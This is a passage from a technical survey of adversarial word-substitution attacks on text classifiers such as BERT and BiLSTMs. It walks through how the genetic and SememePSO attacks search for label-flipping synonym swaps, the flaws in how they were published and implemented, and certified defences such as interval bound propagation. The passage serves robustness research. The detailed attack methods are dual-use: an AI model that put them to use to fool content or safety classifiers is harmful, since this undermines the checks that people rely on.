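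The attack applies Perturb to the original sentence 60 times to create the first generation. In each generation it looks up the target label's probability for every sentence, and it stops if the sentence with the highest probability is classified as the target label. Otherwise it copies that sentence unchanged into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with children. For each child it draws two parents with probability proportional to their target-label probabilities, takes each word from either parent with equal chance, and applies Perturb to the result. If one parent has a useful change near the beginning and the other has one near the end, a child can inherit both. The attack ends after 20 generations if no sentence has received the target label.

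Even a population of 60 sentences can fail on the two-word example. Perturb always takes the best substitute at the position it picks, so the only substitutes in the first generation are a1 and b1. Alzantot and colleagues describe the inserted word both as one that increases the target probability and as the best of the remaining candidates. These descriptions differ when every candidate lowers the probability. If each replacement must be an improvement, the whole population gets stuck at a1 with b1. If Perturb inserts the best remaining candidate even when it lowers the probability, it can replace a1 with a2, which lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.20, and then reach 0.60 by adding b2.

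In the original experiments, the attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily to a single sentence succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Both searches used the same substitutes, so the difference comes from keeping a population and from the extra queries this takes. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average on one graphics processor.

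Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They changed only the hypothesis, which averages nine words in the SNLI dataset they used. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs. The greedy version never succeeded within the 25% limit on changed words, so they reported no figure for it.

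### Sentences as particles

Particle swarm optimisation, which Eberhart and Kennedy introduced in 1995, also keeps a population of candidates, but the candidates move instead of producing children. In its standard form each candidate, or particle, is a point in space with a velocity. The search remembers the best point that each particle has visited (its individual best) and the best point that any particle has visited (the global best). At every step it updates each coordinate x and its velocity v:

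new v = ω·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x)

new x = x + new v

Here p and g are the values of the same coordinate in the individual best and the global best, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. The inertia weight ω determines how much of the old velocity remains. The term p − x is positive when x is below p, which pushes x up, and zero when they are equal.

Zang and colleagues adapted this method to sentences and combined it with sememe substitutes from HowNet, in an attack commonly known as SememePSO. It changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It looks up substitutes for each word's dictionary form, then restores the ending, so a plural noun stays plural. It draws all substitutes from the sets for the original words, so its search space has the product form B(x), apart from the limit on changed words. A certificate for the same HowNet sets could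 therefore cover the attack.

Each particle is a version of the sentence, with one word per coordinate. Its score is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label. Velocities can't be added to words as they can to numbers, so the velocity v at each position determines how likely the word there is to change. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−v) converts the velocity into a probability. A velocity of 0 gives 50%, and larger velocities give higher probabilities.

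The attack starts with 60 particles, each a copy of the original sentence with one randomly chosen word replaced, so the swarm begins close to the original. It draws the initial velocities at random between −1 and 1. In the two-word example, about 15 particles would start at each of the four single replacements, including a2. A particle at a2 then needs only one more random replacement to reach the adversarial sentence, whereas a greedy search would have discarded a2.

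After each iteration the attack stops if any particle gets the target label. Otherwise it updates the velocities. Write x for a particle's current word at some position, and p and g for the words there in its individual best and in the global best. The published formula is

new v = ω·v + (1 − ω)·[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight falls as the iteration number t rises to its maximum T, which is 20:

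ω = (0.8 − 0.2)·(T − t)/T + 0.2.

Zang and colleagues wanted the particles to range widely at first and gather around the best sentences towards the end. Two movement probabilities serve the same purpose:

Pᵢ = 0.8 − (t/T)·(0.8 − 0.2)

P_g = 0.2 + (t/T)·(0.8 − 0.2)

A particle first moves towards the best sentence it has found (its individual best) with probability Pᵢ, then towards the best sentence the whole swarm has found (the global best) with probability P_g. In each move, every word changes to the corresponding word of that best sentence with a probability given by the word's velocity. Early moves are mostly towards the individual best, and later moves are mostly towards the global best.

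Finally, the attack may mutate the particle by replacing another word, with probability

Pₘ = max(0, 1 − 2·E/D),

where D is the number of words in the sentence and E is the number that differ from the original. For a 20-word sentence with two changed words, the probability is 0.8. It falls to 0.5 with five changed words and to zero with ten. This slows the drift away from the original but does not enforce the 25% limit on changed words.

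### One update at iteration 10

Halfway through the search on the earlier 20-word review about thin plot and tired jokes, at t = 10, ω, Pᵢ and P_g are all 0.5. Suppose a particle has replaced only the word "thin", using "slight", and every velocity is 0.2. The particle's individual best has "slight" and "weary". The global best has "slight", "worn" and, in place of "warm", "tender".

| Current word | Individual best | Global best | Sum in brackets | New velocity | Chance of change in a move |
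|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slight | slight | slight | 2 | 1.1 | 75% |
| warm | warm | tender | 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| tired | weary | worn | −2 | −0.9 | 29% |

The new velocity for "tired", for example, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.9. The particle moves towards its individual best with probability 0.5, and if it does, "tired" becomes "weary" with probability 0.29, which makes 14% overall. The second move has the same overall chance of putting "worn" in that position, whichever word is there. After both moves, the probabilities are about 14% for "worn", 12% for "weary" and 73% for "tired". "Warm" becomes "tender" with probability 0.5 × 0.52, or 26%. "Slight" has a 75% chance of being replaced in each move, but the replacement is also "slight", so the word stays the same.

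These probabilities work against the purpose of the search. The word that differs from both best sentences is the least likely to change, and if it continues to differ, further updates push its velocity towards −2 and its chance of changing towards 12%. The word most likely to change is one that already matches both. The published version for sentences thus reverses the effect of the standard formula, in which p − x is zero when a particle already agrees with the best position and pulls it closer when it does not.

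Reversing the sign of I fixes this. "Tired" then gets a velocity of 1.1 and a 75% chance of changing in each move, so it has only a 39% chance of remaining after both moves.

### What the code does

TextAttack reimplements the search with the reversed sign. Its comparison function returns −3 for equal words and 3 for different ones. The published maximum velocity is 1, but TextAttack's documentation attributes the value of 3 to the original paper, quoting a passage that gives a range of 0.047 to 0.953 for the probability of change. With a maximum velocity of 3, "tired" would have about a 95% chance of changing in each move.

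The effect also depends on which sentence the program starts from. TextAttack's function for moving a particle copies words from a target sentence into a source sentence with the given probabilities. If the particle is the source, a probability of 95% means that most of the words that differ from the best sentence are replaced. But at least one version of the program's main loop passes the best sentence as the source and the particle as the target. The result then keeps most of the particle's own words, which cancels the effect of the reversed sign.

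The published success rates came from running a program, so an error in the printed formula would not make them wrong. The error would matter to anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper or assumes that every result labelled "PSO" comes from the same search. If particles rarely copy words from the best sentences, mutation has to make most of the word changes.

Mutation is also different: Zang and colleagues describe it as a random replacement, whereas TextAttack finds the best substitute at every position, then picks among these with probability proportional to how much each improves the score. It creates the initial swarm the same way. In the two-word example, about 80% of the particles would start with a1 and 20% with b1, and none with a2 or b2. TextAttack's packaged attack also forbids changing the same word twice, so a particle with a1 cannot switch to a2. It can only reach the combination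 of a1 and b1, where the greedy search stopped.

The packaged attack's list of constraints does not include the 25% limit on changed words, so the attack succeeds more easily when many words need to change. It also accepts any wrong label, while Zang and colleagues required a particular one, and this makes success easier on tasks with more than two labels.

TextAttack also contains LEAP, a later variant of the search. LEAP sets each particle's inertia weight according to its score, and always mutates by making the single best replacement. It also scales each word's probability of changing so that the probabilities add up to one over the sentence, so a move changes about one word on average. In the original search, each position has an independent probability of changing, so a single move can change many words.

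### Access and queries

SememePSO needs score-based access because it uses the target label's probability to pick the individual and global bests. OpenAttack, another open-source toolkit, lists both SememePSO and the genetic attack as score-based.

The number of queries depends heavily on how mutation works. If mutation replaces words purely at random, the attack classifies 60 sentences at the start and 60 after each of 20 iterations, for at most 1,260 queries. The genetic attack with the same population size and number of generations calls Perturb 1,240 times, and each call tests up to four candidates. It therefore uses up to 4,960 queries, or 6,160 if it also classifies every sentence again to compare the population.

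TextAttack's mutation needs many more queries. Suppose each of the ten content words in the 20-word review has 11 sememe substitutes. Creating the initial swarm then takes 110 queries, one for each possible replacement. For a particle with two changed words, each mutation tests all 88 replacements at the other eight positions. With a mutation probability of 0.8 and 60 particles, this takes about 4,200 queries per iteration and roughly 85,000 over 20 iterations. For a 100-word review with 50 content words and 14 substitutes for each, the same calculation gives around 700,000. Most attacks stop well before the last iteration, and storing earlier results avoids repeated runs, but a failed attack can come close to these totals.

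A PWWS-style greedy search would use at most 140 queries on the 20-word review with the same substitutes. Zang and colleagues found that the particle swarm outperformed the genetic search at every population size and number of iterations they tested, with the largest advantage when both were small. However, the two attacks can use different numbers of queries for the same number of iterations, so this comparison does not show which is more query-efficient.

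### How much comes from the substitutes and how much from the search

Zang and colleagues attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. They sampled 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: IMDB, the one-sentence film reviews of SST-2, and the sentence pairs of SNLI. They used only texts of 10 to 100 words. IMDB reviews average 234 words, so the IMDB results cover only the shorter reviews. On SNLI, the attack changed only the hypothesis, and it succeeded only if the model predicted the specific target label rather than the third label.

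SememePSO succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of the IMDB reviews, 91.2% of the SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of the SNLI pairs. Against the BiLSTM, it succeeded on 100%, 93.8% and 73.4%. Zang and colleagues combined three sources of substitutes with three search methods to separate the effects of the two. One of these search methods is the greedy search from PWWS. The table shows success rates against BERT.

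| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | Greedy | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet synonyms | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet synonyms | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet synonyms | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet sememes | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
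| HowNet sememes | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The particle swarm with counter-fitted neighbours and the genetic search with sememes are missing because their published results are identical on all three datasets and against both models. At least one set of results is almost certainly a copying error, so neither is usable.

In the remaining rows, replacing WordNet synonyms with sememes on SST-2 raised the success rate by 10.2 points under greedy search and by 10.3 under the particle swarm. Replacing greedy search with the swarm added 16.3 points with synonyms and 16.4 with sememes. The two improvements were nearly independent on this dataset, and the change in search method contributed more.

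Whether the swarm or the sememes help more depends on the length of the text. On IMDB, the swarm added 18.2 points with sememes, while sememes added only 2.5 with the swarm. A review of up to 100 words has so many positions that three or four substitutes for each are usually enough. On SNLI, where texts are shorter, sememes added 16.3 points with the swarm, and the swarm added 12.6 with sememes.

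Short hypotheses leave few sentences to search. In a ten-word hypothesis, the 25% limit allows two changes. If five of the words have three synonyms each, there are 1 + 15 + 90 = 106 allowed sentences, and an attacker could test them all with fewer queries than a greedy attack on a longer sentence would need. With 13 substitutes per word, close to the average that Zang and colleagues counted for sememes on SNLI, there are 1 + 65 + 1,690 = 1,756 allowed sentences, which may include adversarial ones that no search of the 106 could find.

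The genetic search also showed much of the swarm's advantage over greedy search. With WordNet synonyms on IMDB, the success rate against BERT was 73.0% with greedy search, 92.9% with the genetic search and 96.2% with the swarm. The swarm beat the genetic search in all six comparisons with these synonyms, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. However, the genetic search did worse than greedy search against the BiLSTM on SNLI, succeeding on 51.4% of pairs compared with 57.7%.

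The experiment also shows that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the setting. Alzantot and colleagues reported success rates of 97% on IMDB and 70% on SNLI for their attack. When Zang and colleagues ran it against their own BiLSTM, the rates were 86.9% and 44.4%. The victim models differed, and the IMDB rate was lower even though Zang and colleagues allowed slightly more changes to the reviews.

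### Whether readers still saw the original label

An attack on a sentiment classifier is valid only if the new words preserve the review's sentiment. In one IMDB review that called a film one of the "worst" of its genre, the genetic attack changed "worst" to "biggest", which removed the criticism. SememePSO changed it to "seediest", which is odd but still negative.

Zang and colleagues had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 200 adversarial SST-2 sentences for each attack and victim model. Three workers labelled each sentence positive or negative, and the sentence counted as valid if the majority gave it the original label.

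| Sentences | Valid, made against the BiLSTM | Valid, made against BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 65.5% | 74.5% |
| PWWS | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| SememePSO | 70.5% | 72.0% |

By the same test, 90.0% of the original sentences were valid, so the workers disagreed with one in ten of the dataset's own labels. SememePSO's rate was about 18 to 20 points lower. All three attacks did significantly worse than the originals, but the differences between SememePSO and the other two were not statistically significant, and the order changes with the victim model. With 200 sentences per attack, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of five points.

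Sememes gave the attack more than three times as many substitutes per word as WordNet, with no measurable loss of validity. But the experiment checked validity only for sentiment, not for SNLI, where swapping one food for another can change the correct answer. For example, a premise that mentions a pie may entail a hypothesis about a pie but not the same hypothesis about ham. Some of the 78.9% success rate on SNLI may therefore come from pairs where the substitution changed the correct answer and BERT's new answer was right.

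Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity gives a rough estimate of how often it produces a successful adversarial sentence that readers would still label as before. Against BERT on SST-2, if the rated sentences were typical, 1,000 attempts would produce about 657 such sentences with SememePSO, 493 with the genetic attack and 430 with PWWS. Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's filters to allow 20 neighbours instead of eight, at up to twice the distance, and to keep ten after the language-model check instead of four. Its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but its validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, which leaves about 472 valid sentences per 1,000 attempts, slightly fewer than with the original filters.

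The workers also rated how natural each sentence seemed, from 1 for machine-generated to 3 for written by a person. SememePSO's sentences averaged 2.21 and 2.18 against the two models, not significantly different from the originals' 2.30. The workers evidently found it easier to disagree with the label of an altered sentence than to spot that a machine had altered it. Against BERT, SememePSO changed an average of 8.2% of the words on SST-2 and 3.7% on IMDB, compared with 10.4% and 7.4% for the genetic attack.

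Alzantot and colleagues had obtained a higher figure for the genetic attack. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 adversarial IMDB reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. A review of up to 100 words usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so its sentiment can stay clear after a few bad substitutions that would obscure the sentiment of a single sentence. Their study also counted individual responses instead of majority votes, so the two percentages measure slightly different things.

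### Transfer and retraining

Zang and colleagues tested whether sentences made to fool the BiLSTM would also fool BERT, and vice versa. Lower accuracy on these sentences means the attack transfers better. On SST-2, BERT correctly classified 64.7% of the sentences SememePSO had made against the BiLSTM, and the BiLSTM correctly classified 58.1% of those made against BERT. SememePSO transferred best in five of six comparisons, but its lead over PWWS on SST-2 was only 0.2 points in one direction and 0.6 in the other. The exception was on SNLI, where PWWS transferred better from BERT to the BiLSTM.

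These figures probably overstate how many sentences fool both models. Workers gave the original label to only about 70% of SememePSO's SST-2 sentences. If a substitution has changed the sentiment, a good classifier should change its answer, but the transfer test counts that as an error. Both models also misclassify some unaltered sentences.

Adding adversarial sentences to the training data did little to defend against any of these attacks. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 training reviews from IMDB, added the results to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The model learned to classify nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on test reviews.

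Zang and colleagues repeated the experiment on SST-2 with 692 adversarial sentences, equal to 10% of the training set. The table shows the change in each attack's success rate against the retrained BiLSTM, in percentage points.

| Attack on the retrained model | Success before retraining | Trained on genetic examples | Trained on PWWS examples | Trained on SememePSO examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
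| Genetic attack | 67.7% | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 |
| PWWS | 73.3% | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 |
| SememePSO | 93.8% | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that training on SememePSO's examples improves robustness more than training on another attack's examples, even against that other attack. This holds for the genetic attack but not for PWWS, whose success fell slightly more after training on its own examples. A difference of half a point is five sentences in 1,000 and could easily come from chance in training.

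Training on 692 SememePSO sentences, selected by hand to make sure that each still deserved its original label, lowered the attack's success rate by 4.33 points, compared with 2.93 without hand selection. Removing mislabeled sentences should help because the model learns wrong classifications from them. SememePSO still succeeded on 89.5% of the sentences it attacked.

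## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all the allowed sentences in one calculation, whereas an attack tests them one at a time. IBP starts with lower and upper bounds on each number in the word vectors, uses them to compute bounds on each number in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the correct label still scores highest with the least favourable output values within the bounds, no allowed combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

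Interval bound propagation (IBP) assumes the worst case at every step, as if an adversary could set each number in the network separately. It produces a range of scores, not a sentence that could be run through the classifier, so "interval-based attack" is a loose name for a bound. IBP also requires the model's weights and every word's substitution set, so it is useful to a model's owner who wants a guarantee but of little use to an outsider who wants to fool the model.

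### A box around each word's substitutes

Researchers first applied IBP to image classifiers, where each pixel can vary within a small range. A word can only jump between a few separate vectors, so Jia and colleagues first turn these vectors into ranges. Write φ(w)ⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of word w. The limits for position i are

ℓᵢⱼ = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ among the words w in S(x, i)

uᵢⱼ = the largest φ(w)ⱼ among the words w in S(x, i).

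Together, the limits describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the substitutes' vectors. A 200-word review with 300 numbers per word has 60,000 pairs of limits, no matter how many variants the substitutes allow.

The drawback is that the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. In an example with a two-word sentence and two-number vectors, the first vector in each row belongs to the original word.

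| Position | Allowed vectors | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5), (0.4, −0.1) | 0.4 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Word 2 | (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.0) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.3 |

The classifier adds the two first numbers, subtracts the two second numbers and adds 0.2. A positive score means the correct label. There are only six sentences, so it is easy to check them all.

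| | Word 2 is (0.1, 0.3) | Word 2 is (0.2, 0.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 is (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Word 1 is (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Word 1 is (0.4, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every score is at least 0.1, so the classifier is robust on this sentence. IBP takes each word's lowest first number and highest second number, which gives a lower bound of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the sentence. The corner it uses for word 2, (0.1, 0.3), is a real word. For word 1, it uses (0.4, 0.5), which combines the first number of one substitute with the second number of another and doesn't match any word. This corner accounts for the whole difference of 0.2 between the bound and the true minimum.

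### Passing the limits from layer to layer

A linear layer multiplies each input by a fixed weight aⱼ and adds up the results and a constant b. The output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. If cⱼ is the midpoint of an input's range and hⱼ is half its width, the output lies within

(Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ + b) ± Σⱼ |aⱼ|hⱼ.

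In the example, the midpoints give a score of 0.7 and the half-widths add up to 0.8, so the computed range is −0.1 to 1.5. The true range is 0.1 to 1.2.

Many networks then apply a function that never falls as its input rises, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. Applying the function to both limits gives the output range. ReLU turns the range −0.1 to 1.5 into 0 to 1.5, and the sigmoid turns the same range into probabilities from 47.5% to 81.8%. These two rules are sufficient for simple convolutional networks.

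Jia and colleagues added rules for recurrent networks and for attention, which lets a network weigh some words more heavily than others. Their recurrent network is an LSTM, which multiplies numbers by gates to control how much information passes on. When two numbers each lie within a range, their smallest and largest possible products occur at the endpoints of those ranges, so the rule computes all four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. For example, if a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and the number it multiplies lies between −0.5 and 1.0, the four products are −0.10, 0.20, −0.45 and 0.90, so the resulting range is −0.45 to 0.90.

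Attention compares words by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. IBP bounds each product and adds the limits. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The weight of word c is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits:

highest weight of c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ) over all j other than c).

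A word's weight is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and the other scores are at their lower limits, and lowest when these limits are swapped. Suppose the first of three words has a score between 1 and 2 and the others have scores between 0 and 1. The highest possible weights are 0.79, 0.42 and 0.42. Each is attainable on its own, but they can't occur together because they add up to 1.63 and the weights must add up to 1. Interval bound propagation passes the three ranges to the next layer without this restriction, so that layer's bounds also cover combinations of weights that can't occur.

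Interval bound propagation ends with a range for each label's score. The sentence is certified if the correct label's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other label. With two labels and a single score, as in the example, the lower limit has to be above zero.

### Training a network to be certifiable

The limits are ordinary functions of the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve them. During training, Jia and colleagues minimise

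(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper limit on the loss over all allowed texts),

where the loss falls as the probability of the correct label rises and κ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the original sentence has a score of 0.8 and a standard logarithmic loss of 0.37. The bound of −0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.74, while the worst real sentence would give 0.64. With κ = 0.8, the value used for film reviews, the total is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.67. Most of the pressure is on the bound, including the part of it that comes from the impossible corner.

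Full-sized boxes can be too difficult for an untrained network, so the boxes start with no width and grow during training. A number ε sets how far each limit extends from the original word's value towards the limit of the full-sized box. In the example, the lower limit is the original score of 0.8 at ε = 0, 0.35 at ε = 0.5, and −0.1 at ε = 1. For the convolutional network on IMDB, ε rose from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to 0.8 over 40 epochs (passes through the training data).

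Raising ε gradually helped more than raising κ gradually. When both rose gradually, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews (reviews set aside for tuning) was 72.5%. It was 74.5% with κ fixed at its final value and ε still rising, but 65.3% with both fixed. A bag-of-words model, a simpler network that averages the word vectors, reached 69.8% and 66.3% in the same two settings. Its worst result was 46.6%, with ε fixed at its final value and κ rising gradually. One possible reason is that training first produced weights that didn't account for the bound, and these were then hard to change.

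Training also reshapes the boxes, because the network passes each fixed GloVe vector through a learned linear layer and a ReLU before it computes the limits. In the example, suppose a linear layer without the ReLU subtracted each word's second number from its first. Word 1's substitutes would become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and word 2's would become −0.2 and 0.2. The lower limit would then be 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the sentence would be certified, although every real sentence would have the same score as before. Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on development reviews when they left out the learned layer or drew the box before it.

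### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

The table shows accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy, on the same 1,000 IMDB test reviews. Both are measured over all the reviews, including those the network misclassified before any words were substituted.

| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional | Recurrent (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.6% and 0.8% | 7.9% and 0.1% | 6.9% and 0.0% |
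| With randomly altered copies | 34.6% and 3.5% | 35.2% and 0.3% | 33.0% and 0.0% |
| On the interval bound | 70.5% and 68.9% | 75.0% and 74.2% | 64.7% and 63.0% |

The two figures differ by less than two points for the networks trained on the bound, so there is little doubt about their robust accuracy. IBP can certify almost nothing for the other networks.

An ordinary network can contain weights whose effects cancel out on real words but not in the bound. Suppose two substitutes have the vectors (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), and a layer computes ten times the first number minus ten times the second. The result is 0 for both words, but the box also contains (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), so the calculated range is −4 to 4. Standard training and augmentation compute the loss only on actual sentences, where this pair of weights is harmless, and similar pairs can widen the ranges further in every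 later layer. Training on the bound penalises the −4 directly, so it favours weights for which the interval calculation is nearly exact.

This also restricts what the network can learn. On unaltered reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% with standard training to 81% with interval training. Even on its training reviews, the interval-trained network reached only 86%, and Jia and colleagues could not improve this by making the network wider or deeper. They suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

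Interval training changed the kind of mistakes the network made as well as their number. When the genetic attack fooled the interval-trained network on a development review, it usually did so by changing a couple of words. Long chains of small changes, which were common against the other networks, almost never worked. Before the attack, the interval-trained network was more than 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the standard network and 87% for the augmented one.

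On SNLI sentence pairs, where only the hypothesis could change, an interval-trained bag-of-words model had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% certified accuracy, similar to the results on IMDB. Augmentation gave 68.5% accuracy under attack, much closer to interval training than on IMDB, probably because random sampling covers more of the variants of a short sentence. IBP could certify only 7.7% of pairs for the augmented model. On unaltered pairs, interval training lowered the bag-of-words model's accuracy from 83% to 79%.

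The LSTM was the weakest of the three interval-trained networks on IMDB. It processes a review word by word, so the limits pass through hundreds of steps and can widen at each one. But length alone does not make a certificate impossible. Jia and colleagues trained another LSTM to tell whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. They certified the network on all 1,000 test sequences, which were three to ten words long.

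Certification is fast once the network is trained. Certifying 1,000 reviews for the interval-trained convolutional network took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. Most of the computation is in training, where each epoch takes two to four times as long as a standard one. IBP certifies very little for networks with standard training, so the owner of an existing classifier usually has to train a new one to benefit.

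### When only a few words may change

The boxes let every word change at once, so they cover far too much when an attacker may change at most δ words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a different starting region for this case.

Write x₀ for the word vectors of the whole original sentence, joined into one long list, and p₁, …, p_M for the same list after each possible single substitution. The region consists of all weighted averages of x₀ and the points

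x₀ + δ · (pₘ − x₀), for m from 1 to M.

Each of these points scales one substitution by a factor of δ. A sentence with δ substitutions at different positions is the average of δ such points, so the region contains it. Sentences with fewer substitutions are averages that also include x₀. IBP bounds the first layer by running it on all M + 1 points and taking the smallest and largest value of each output. It then continues as before.

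Suppose ten words in a review can each lower a linear score by up to 0.1, and the attacker may change three. Letting all ten words change allows for a drop of 1.0. The exaggerated points allow for a drop of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is exact. The region gives a looser bound when one word matters much more than the others, because the bound can include that word's effect δ times. In the earlier two-word example, changing word 1 to (0.6, 0.5) lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1. With δ = 1 the bound is 0.1, which is exact. With δ = 2, the exaggerated substitution lowers the score to −0.6, a looser bound than the −0.1 from the boxes.

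When δ is small, every variant of a short sentence can also be tested. Huang and colleagues did this for one-sentence film reviews with up to three synonym substitutions, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants. Their exhaustive test gives the exact robust accuracy instead of a bound.

| Training | Unaltered sentences | Under the HotFlip attack | All variants tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
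| With randomly altered copies | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| On HotFlip's adversarial sentences | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| On the interval bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Interval training gave the highest robust accuracy, but it was only 1.9 points better than training on adversarial sentences, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by 3.3 points. With so few variants, HotFlip found most of the harmful ones, so its estimate of robust accuracy was close to the true value for every network.

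The attack was much less reliable when there were more variants. In an experiment on typing errors, up to three letters in a sentence could each change to a neighbour on the keyboard, and a sentence could have over 1.4 million variants. The network trained on HotFlip's sentences had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tested every variant. For the interval-trained network, both figures were 73.1%. The experiment changed spelling rather than substituting words, but it shows how far an attack score can overstate robustness, especially for a model trained against the same attack.

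### Word vectors that make the boxes smaller

Huang and colleagues also found that IBP could certify more examples when they replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together. The largest increase, 33.2%, was for a network with standard training and an attacker limited to one substitution.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors for this purpose. For each word, their method finds the largest difference between the word and any of its synonyms in each coordinate and adds these differences up. In the two-word example, the differences for word 1 are 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. For word 2 the total is 0.4. The training loss for a word is

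(total difference) − (average distance to some random other words, with each distance capped at α) + α.

Minimising the first term pulls synonyms together. The second term pushes unrelated words apart until the distance between them reaches α, which is 10 in the main experiments. The first term alone would not be enough, because halving every word vector and doubling the weights of the next layer would halve all the boxes without changing the classifier or its bounds. Synonyms therefore have to move closer together relative to other words.

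Summing the differences over all coordinates gave a certified accuracy of 84.78% on IMDB, compared with 60.60% using only the largest difference. This fits the formula for linear layers, in which the width of every input adds to the width of the output.

The table shows certified accuracy for a convolutional network with several window sizes.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training alone | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
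| New word vectors, then one epoch of standard training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New word vectors and interval training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The middle row is the most surprising because the classifier itself had no interval training. Most of the looseness on these shallow networks therefore seems to come from the boxes at the input. However, the standard training was very short, and certified accuracy fell when it continued.

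The 84.78% depends partly on which words the classifier reads. Wang and colleagues kept words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, which have no substitutes. When they deleted these words, as Jia and colleagues had done, certified accuracy was 82.40% with the new vectors and 76.16% without them, so the vectors improved it by 6.2 points instead of 8.1.

With interval training alone, the network's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 74.9%, lower than the certified 76.73%. The two figures are consistent because the attack ran on only 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, so a difference of under two points could be due to chance. With the new word vectors, accuracy under attack was 86.1%.

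Wang and colleagues also tested training on only some of the substitutes while certifying against all of them. The certified accuracy of interval training alone fell quickly as the share of substitutes used in training shrank. The network with new vectors and standard training was more stable, probably because synonyms of the same word often have similar vectors even if training includes only some of them. Training the new vectors together with the classifier took half as many epochs as interval training alone, and about half an hour on one graphics processor for IMDB.

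### Searching the space between the substitutes

A box is not the tightest simple region around a set of vectors. The convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the vectors, is the smallest convex region that contains them. For a position with T allowed words, its points have the form

w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + … + w_T · v_T,

where v₁ to v_T are the words' vectors and the weights w₁ to w_T are not negative and add up to one. The corner (0.4, 0.5) from the two-word example is outside word 1's hull. For all three of that word's vectors, the first number exceeds the second by at least 0.1, so the same is true of any average of them. The lowest score over the hulls is therefore 0.1, the true minimum.

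This works because the example's classifier is linear, and a linear score over a hull is lowest at one of the original vectors. With several layers, the lowest score may occur anywhere in the hull, and finding it is hard. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) searches for it by gradient descent, using a method called adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC). ASCC adjusts the combination's weights in ten steps to make the classifier's answer as bad as possible. A softmax keeps the weights valid, as in the attack of Guo and colleagues, but ASCC combines only words from the substitution set.

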